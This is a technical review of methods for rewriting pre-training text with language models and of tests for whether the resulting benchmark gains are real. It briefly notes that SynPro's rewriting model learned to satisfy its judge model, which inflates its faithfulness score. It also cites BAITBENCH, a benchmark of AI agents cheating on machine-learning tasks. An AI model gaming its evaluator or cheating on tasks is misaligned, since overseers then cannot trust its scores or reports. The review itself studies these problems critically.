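- **Joining.** They placed all the rewrites of a page one after another, followed by the original. With 32 rewrites, this makes a document of about 24,000 tokens, nearly six times what the model could read at once. Putting the original last worked slightly better than putting it first, perhaps because the model then has to predict a detailed text from simpler versions of it.
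- **Stretching.** They cut the page into 33 equal pieces and had the rewriting model fill each gap with the reasoning and background that lead from the text before it to the text after it. For Tarn Ness, a passage before the sentence about the turf roof might explain why strong wind lifts slates.

| 32 generated texts per page | Data efficiency | Gain on three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rewrites | 1.48 | 5% |
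| Joined rewrites | 1.64 | 6% |
| Stretched pages | 1.80 | 9% |

The gains from joining are easier to interpret than those from stretching, because joining uses the same kind of rewrites in a different order. Stretching requires background knowledge that the page lacks, so some of its lead probably comes from Llama's own training data. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this concern is greater for stretching than for rewriting.

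The advantage of both methods over separate rewrites grew with the number of texts per page. This seems to be mainly because the models could train longer before overfitting. The best runs with 32 texts per page made 32 passes over the human text, compared with 16 for separate rewrites, and took five times as many steps in total. With the settings that were best for separate rewrites, megadocs kept an advantage, but it no longer grew as texts were added. Megadocs also improved predictions on pages of fewer than about 620 tokens, so their benefit is not limited to long documents.

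Kim and colleagues did not try joining question-answer rewrites, though doing so would require no extra resources. Cheng and colleagues had already found that question-answer pairs helped in continued pre-training only when several pages with similar questions appeared together.

### Writing for what the model has not learned

In the studies so far, the rewriting model had no information about what the trained model already knew. Yu and Xiong (2026) add this information in SynPro, the method they present in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*. SynPro extends their earlier RePro to question-answer text and adds the check against the source that RePro lacked for such text. They trained models on a tenth of the text that the usual rule of thumb recommends. For a model of 400 million parameters, that tenth is 0.8 billion tokens.

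1. Two rewriting models with one billion parameters each go through the whole corpus. One rephrases every document. The other reformats it, for example as a question with an answer, a comparison or a chain of reasoning.
2. The main model trains on the originals and the rewrites until its loss on a reference set stops falling. The reference set is FLAN, a collection of language tasks phrased as instructions.
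3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the two rewriting models to suit the main model's current state.
4. They rewrite the corpus again, the team adds the new text to the old, and the main model resumes training. The process ends when a whole round fails to lower the reference loss, which took three rounds.

The reward has three parts:

reward = quality + faithfulness + 3 × influence

Quality is the DataMan score, as in RePro. For rephrasing, faithfulness is 1 only if the text passes all three of RePro's tests, for similarity, structure and length, which RePro scored separately. For reformatting, a small judge model decides whether the source supports the output.

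Influence estimates how much training on a text would help the main model with the reference set. To avoid training on each text separately, Yu and Xiong briefly train a copy of the main model on the reference set and measure how much its loss on each new text falls. If training on the reference set makes a text easier to predict, training on that text should help with the reference set, because for small updates the effect is about equal in both directions.

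They report the results as a recovery ratio:

recovery ratio = (score − score with repetition) / (score with fresh text − score with repetition)

The model trained on fresh text saw as many tokens as the SynPro model, but never the same ones twice. At 400 million parameters, average accuracy on nine tests was 46.75% with repetition, 50.27% with SynPro and 51.21% with fresh text. SynPro therefore made up 3.52 of the 4.46 points that the shortage of text had cost, or 79%. Removing parts of the method shows what each contributes:

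| Training text | Recovery ratio | HellaSwag | CommonsenseQA | ARC-Challenge | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals, repeated | 0% | 35.2 | 33.6 | 26.8 | 79.2 |
| SynPro | 79% | 38.7 | 38.8 | 32.8 | 85.4 |
| No rephrasing | 41% | 35.2 | 37.6 | 27.4 | 82.7 |
| No reformatting | 29% | 38.3 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 80.7 |
| No reinforcement learning | 39% | 35.4 | 32.6 | 31.4 | 83.2 |
| Fresh text | 100% | 43.0 | 36.9 | 32.1 | 85.1 |

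Removing reformatting lowers scores most on CommonsenseQA and the two science tests, and hardly changes HellaSwag. HellaSwag falls to the level of plain repetition when rephrasing is removed. Question-answer text seems to help the model recall and apply knowledge, but the model also needs rewritten prose to get better at continuing ordinary prose. ARC-Challenge scores depend on both operations. These are all single runs, so a difference of a point or two may be noise.

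The recovery ratio was 106% at 1.1 billion parameters and 124% at 2 billion, but this doesn't mean that rewriting a small corpus is better than having ten or more times as much human text. On HellaSwag alone, the ratio was between 42% and 49% at all three sizes, and high scores on tests such as CommonsenseQA raised the overall ratio. The influence reward favours text that helps with FLAN's tasks, which resemble those tests more than web pages do, so familiarity with the format could explain part of the result. It can't explain all of it, because the 1.1-billion-parameter model also got better at predicting held-out web text, with a loss of 2.77 compared with 2.86 for repetition.

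Reinforcement learning also made the reformatted text more faithful. The judge model accepted 96.1% of SynPro's outputs, compared with 34.8% of those from the same rewriting model without this training. The first figure overstates SynPro's faithfulness, because the rewriting model had learned to satisfy this judge. The gap was much smaller in a separate check of whether names in each output also appeared in the source. In 76% of SynPro's texts, more than four fifths of the names did, compared with 62% of texts from the model without reinforcement learning.

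SynPro adds relatively little computation to training. At 1.1 billion parameters, training and running the rewriting models took 118 of 614 GPU-hours. The method also worked when Yu and Xiong built the rewriting models from their own 400-million-parameter model instead of an outside one, with a recovery ratio of 68%. This is encouraging for developers working in small languages, which may lack a good rewriting model, but the experiment was in English and still relied on other companies' models to judge the text.

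### When to stop

No fixed number of rewrites suits every corpus. Kim and colleagues found that gains from separate Wikipedia-style rewrites levelled off at about 32 per page, while Kotha and colleagues still saw gains after hundreds of rewrites in four styles. *Synthetic Mixed Training* reports that gains on the same articles level off for every existing method it tested, even with a stronger rewriting model.

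A developer can look for the plateau by generating text in batches that each double the total, and testing the model after each batch. The test should use questions that people wrote from the source documents and that the rewriting model never saw. The loss on the rewrites doesn't show the plateau, because it keeps falling as the model memorises them. On QuALITY, the gain was 16.6 points over about nine doublings, an average of about 1.8 points per doubling, and the last doubling takes as many tokens as all the earlier ones combined. The developer should stop when a doubling adds less than the difference between two runs with different random seeds, or too little to justify the extra training.

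Growing overlap between rewrites of the same document is an earlier warning, and it can be measured without training a model. If self-BLEU, a measure of this overlap, is high and still climbing, the prompt is mostly producing versions the model has already seen.

When rewriting a corpus in one form stops improving results, the model may still be able to learn more from the same text in another form. In the Active Reading experiments, scores from question-answer pairs levelled off at around 48, while more varied forms reached 66 on the same articles. In SynPro, the share of rewrites with a positive influence fell quickly as the main model memorised them, and rose again when updated rewriting models produced new ones. A developer should therefore try another form before giving up on a corpus.

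Retrieval can help show whether more rewriting is worthwhile. If putting the source passages in the prompt raises the score far above what training achieved, as it did with the anatomy textbooks, the documents still contain something the model has not learned. If retrieval adds little, more rewriting is unlikely to help with those questions.

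## Testing whether the gain is real

Most benchmarks for base models consist of questions and answers, as does the text that question-answer rewriting produces. A model trained on that text may therefore score higher because the format is familiar, even if it has learned nothing more. This format familiarity could explain much of WRAP's gain on TruthfulQA, among other results. Such a gain has some value, since people do ask language models questions. But instruction tuning teaches the same format with far less text, so format familiarity alone would be a poor reason to rewrite hundreds of billions of tokens.

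### Giving every model the same practice

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) named the general problem "training on the test task." A developer can do this without any leaked test questions, by adding instruction data to pre-training, turning text into questions and answers, or simply choosing a corpus for its benchmark scores.

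They tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and on the word problems of GSM8K. They divided the models at November 2023, roughly when technical reports began to mention such practices, and fitted this formula:

score = chance + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

C is the pre-training compute, c is the point where scores start to rise above guessing, and α is how fast they rise after that. N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. This lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

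The remedy was to train every model on the same practice questions before comparing them. Each model made three passes over about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks (30 million tokens) for MMLU, and over 600,000 mathematical problems (200 million tokens) for GSM8K. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little, which left the newer models with a small lead that was not statistically significant.

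The team also tested the remedy by deliberately creating the problem. They gave copies of the older models one pass of practice, which gave those copies a slightly larger lead than the newer models had. The lead disappeared after both groups received further practice.

Another experiment points more directly to format. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, where testers normally score the text of each answer, the newer models had no significant lead. When the team listed the options with letters, as MMLU does, the newer models had a large lead. On MMLU, their lead disappeared when the team scored the answer text instead. The newer models apparently didn't know more but were better at picking letters.

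The remedy is harder to interpret when the practice teaches more than a format. Working through 600,000 problems also teaches mathematics, so the fact that the newer models lost their lead on GSM8K doesn't prove that they had learned only a format. This may not matter much to a developer, because a gain that 200 million tokens of practice can reproduce is a weak reason for a huge rewriting project. The study also compares whole families of models, which differ in many ways besides their share of question-answer text. It shows how large the effect can be, but each rewriting experiment needs its own check.

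### Where the FinePhrase gain comes from

Niklaus and colleagues scored the text of each answer, not its letter, and put three worked examples in each prompt. Practice at choosing letters therefore can't explain their results, but practice at reading a passage and answering a question about it still could. With SmolLM2 as the rewriting model, text rewritten as tables raised the SQuAD score by 18.72 points over DCLM, and text rewritten as FAQs raised the ARC-Easy score by 7.92 points, while HellaSwag and PIQA scores fell.

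SQuAD counts for a twelfth of the average, so an 18.72-point gain on it adds 1.56 points overall. Repeated runs of what appears to be the same table mixture averaged 17.25, about 3.5 points above DCLM. SQuAD therefore accounts for a little under half of the gain. The question after each table is also close to what SQuAD tests.

Averaging over all four formats gives a similar result. The last column multiplies each difference by the test's weight in the overall score.

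| Test | Raw DCLM | Rewrites by SmolLM2, half raw text | Contribution to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 42.6 | 59.7 | +1.43 |
| ARC-Easy | 15.3 | 22.5 | +0.60 |
| TriviaQA | 13.8 | 16.8 | +0.25 |
| MMLU Redux | 12.8 | 15.3 | +0.21 |
| DROP | 16.6 | 18.9 | +0.19 |
| GSM8K | 10.9 | 11.7 | +0.14 |
| WikiTableQuestions | 19.3 | 20.5 | +0.10 |
| Three others | n/a | n/a | +0.03 |
| PIQA | 7.4 | 6.5 | −0.05 |
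| HellaSwag | 9.3 | 7.8 | −0.12 |
| Overall | 13.77 | 16.55 | +2.78 |

With DROP as the only reading test, the lead falls from 2.8 points to about 1.5, so familiarity with SQuAD's format could account for around half of the gain. The result is less robust when Gemma 3 1B is the rewriting model. The FAQ mixture then led DCLM by 0.68 points, and 0.64 of those points came from SQuAD.

Rewrites without questions help show how much of the gain comes from the questions themselves. In the Gemma runs, plain continuations of FineWeb-HQ pages gave about three quarters of the FAQs' gain over the raw text on ARC-Easy, so most of that gain evidently didn't need questions. On SQuAD, the continuations gave only a little over half of the FAQs' gain, so the questions seem to have helped there.

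The benefit also depended heavily on the raw corpus. Mixing FineWeb-HQ with tutorials made from it raised the average by about 2.5 points. Mixing DCLM with its own tutorials gave 13.69, slightly less than the 13.77 from raw DCLM. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that supposedly better corpora may just contain more of the test task. They give DCLM as an example because its classifier was trained on instruction data. If they are right, DCLM already provides some of what rewriting adds to other corpora.

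Tutorials made from DCLM did much better, at 14.77, when the raw half of the mix was FineWeb-HQ. Part of that improvement may come from combining two corpora. A mixture of raw DCLM and raw FineWeb-HQ would be the obvious control.

### How far the replies go

One reply to the objection is that some gains also appear on open-ended tests, where the model writes its own response. The FineInstructions models of Patel and colleagues did better than raw-text models on realistic requests. But not every kind of question-answer text produces this gain. Training on Diverse QA gave better results than training on raw text on MixEval, but not on MT-Bench-101, a set of open-ended requests, where it scored 3.4 out of 10 against 3.5 for raw text.

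Open-ended tests also reward the format of a helpful reply. On MT-Bench-101, FineInstructions scored 0.4 points higher than raw text at 300 million and 1.8 billion parameters, but slightly lower at 7 billion (4.3 against 4.4). At 7 billion, it still led by almost ten points on MixEval. A model trained on raw text may need only more scale, or a little tuning, to learn how to reply.

A second reply is that the gain remains when every model gets the same tuning. The web-trained models in *It's All Training* still trailed the SYNTH model by a wide margin after brief tuning. However, both web-trained models stayed at chance on MMLU, and the formula above suggests they may have had slightly too little pre-training to do better. After 64,000 practice questions, the older models studied by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues began to rise above chance at about 6 × 10^20 operations of pre-training. A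 600-million-parameter model trained on 158 billion tokens uses about 5.7 × 10^20, counting six operations per parameter per token.

So the web models were roughly at the threshold, and they had been trained on only 40,000 such questions. Their failure on MMLU would be expected even if they had learned well from the web text. The tuning curves from Cheng and colleagues are more favourable to rewriting, but they come from models with 500 million parameters.

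Controlled recall experiments are the best evidence that the gain isn't just familiarity with the question format. In Allen-Zhu and Li's main comparison, every model got the same tuning on questions, yet accuracy still depended enormously on how the biographies were written. Format familiarity can't produce that difference. But the experiments used small models and invented people, so they only establish a mechanism and don't measure how many points it would add on a web corpus.

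A small experiment in *It's All Training* comes closer to measuring this on real documents. The team adapted their 600-million-parameter model to telecommunications with synthetic text made from Wikipedia articles and technical standards. A judge model scored answers to 50 questions from 0 to 100. The original model scored 27.8, a version adapted with Wikipedia alone scored 58.7, and one adapted with both sources scored 67.8. More than three quarters of the improvement came without the standards, and that part includes practice at answering telecom questions as well as facts from Wikipedia. The last 9 points are more likely to reflect what the standards contain, but they are uncertain because the test had only 50 questions.

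Whether a model knows a fact can also depend on the task used to test it. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracks when facts become retrievable during a model's training, using six kinds of task. Once the model could retrieve a fact in another task, it could also retrieve it by the expected point in 72.3% of cases for multiple choice, 49.7% for open questions and 31.9% for sentence completion. A real gain on one kind of test may therefore not carry over to another.

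### Leaked questions, random seeds and budgets

A score can also rise because test questions have leaked into the training text. Niklaus and colleagues looked for documents that share a run of ten words with any item in their tests. They found 735 such documents per billion tokens in their rewrites and 841 in the source, FineWeb-HQ. Even for the combination of prompt and rewriting model with the most matches, they flagged only 0.057% of the documents.

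The rewrites look clean compared with their source, but DCLM had fewer flagged documents, at 365 per billion tokens. Leakage still seems unlikely to explain the rewrites' lead over DCLM. About 30% of the flagged rewrites matched HellaSwag, or about 220 per billion tokens compared with roughly 30 for DCLM, yet DCLM scored higher on that test. Three tests accounted for over 80% of the matches, and SQuAD, which contributed most to the lead, was not one of them.

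However, a search for identical strings is poorly suited to rewritten text. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents cheat on machine-learning tasks, cites evidence that paraphrased test items can get past such searches. Some of the drop from 841 to 735 may therefore be questions that the rewriting model paraphrased. Searching the source documents and discarding every rewrite of a flagged page would be safer.

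*BAITBENCH* also lists researchers' repeated use of the same test as a form of leakage, even though it involves no shared text. Niklaus and colleagues chose their formats by scores on twelve tests and then judged the finished dataset on the same twelve. Holding back a few other tests until the end would have been a useful check.

Luck is easier to rule out. The team trained 72 models, varying both the initial parameters and the order of the documents.

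| Parameters | Raw FineWeb-HQ | Half tables | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.59 ± 0.44 | 14.30 ± 0.20 | 4.71 |
| 1.7 billion | 12.09 ± 0.27 | 17.25 ± 0.16 | 5.16 |
| 2.9 billion | 12.67 ± 0.22 | 17.89 ± 0.19 | 5.22 |
| 6.2 billion | 13.38 ± 0.49 | 18.61 ± 0.20 | 5.23 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations between runs. The 5-point gain over FineWeb-HQ is clearly not luck, but the lead over DCLM is smaller. At 1.7 billion parameters, two single runs could easily differ by 0.6 points by chance. Gemma's tutorials lead DCLM by 0.53 points, which is within that range, and its FAQs lead by 0.68 points, which is barely outside it.

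A gain from format familiarity would also be stable across seeds, so these runs don't settle the main question. If anything, the table supports the objection, because the smallest model with rewrites outscored the largest without them, despite having less than a twelfth of the parameters. It's unlikely that the small model had learned more. The largest model was badly undertrained, at about 3 tokens per parameter, but the small one probably had more practice at the kind of task used in the tests.

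These comparisons matched the number of training tokens but didn't count the compute used for rewriting. The table rewrites took at least 8 GPU-days (192 GPU-hours), while training the model on 21 billion tokens takes, by a rough estimate, 100 to 150 GPU-hours on an H100. With the same total compute, a model could therefore have trained on 50 to 60 billion tokens of raw text. This matters less if many training runs share the same rewrites. Yu and Xiong gave the raw-text model extra training to make up for the compute used in rewriting, and their method still did better.

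Loss on human text is useful alongside all these scores because practice with questions does little to lower it directly. If accuracy rises and the loss falls, familiarity with the format is unlikely to explain the whole gain. If the loss rises instead, the model may have lost general ability while getting better at answering questions, which is a risk for methods such as FineInstructions that leave out raw text. Average loss depends mostly on style and common words, so a more precise measure would be the loss on words that state a fact, such as "1874" in a page about the ferry house at Tarn Ness.

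### A test plan

The following tests are listed roughly from least to most expensive. A developer can run the first four with small models and continue only if the gain remains.

1. Compare with strong baselines. Train one model on the best raw text available, and another on the same text plus a few hundred million tokens of existing questions and answers. Train a third on Wikipedia-style rewrites of the same documents. Use three seeds and equal tokens, then give the raw-text model extra training to match the total cost. If the existing questions produce most of the gain, or raw text catches up at equal cost, the rewriting wasn't worth doing.

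2. Repeat the comparison with a second raw corpus, preferably one that already scores well. Include a mixture of the two raw corpora as a control. A gain that appears with only one corpus, or that the raw mixture matches, would count against the method. The DCLM tutorials failed the first part of this test.

3. Give every model equal format practice. Three passes over 100,000 multiple-choice questions should be enough for a model near 10^21 operations of pre-training, and smaller models need easier tests than MMLU. Score both answer letters and answer text, before and after the practice. If the lead shrinks to the size of the differences between seeds, it was probably due to format, or to a skill that tuning can teach cheaply.

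4. Test facts that occur only in the source documents. Invent 2,000 pages about places like Tarn Ness and divide them in half. One model gets question-answer rewrites of the first half and repeated copies of the second, and another model gets the reverse. Both have then practised the format equally, and neither the web nor the rewriting model can supply the answers. Ask about each page in several ways, including wordings that the rewrites don't use. With 1,000 questions per half, the standard error of a difference is about 2 points. The method fails if the models recall the rewritten pages no better than the repeated ones. If they do better only on questions worded like the rewrites, the benefit is real but narrow.

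5. Try larger models, and increase the training tokens along with the parameters. A lead that shrinks at every size would count against using the method for a large model. With the full set of NVIDIA's rewriting prompts, for example, the MixEval lead over raw text was 0.5 points at 1.8 billion parameters and −0.3 at 7 billion. Wikipedia-style rewriting helped slightly at 400 million parameters in Yu and Xiong's experiments and did harm at 2.8 billion.

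6. Compare the models after full instruction tuning, with the same data and number of steps for each. Use open-ended requests, questions about facts, and some tests that played no part in choosing the prompt. If the raw-text model catches up, rewriting has only moved part of instruction tuning into pre-training, at a much higher price.
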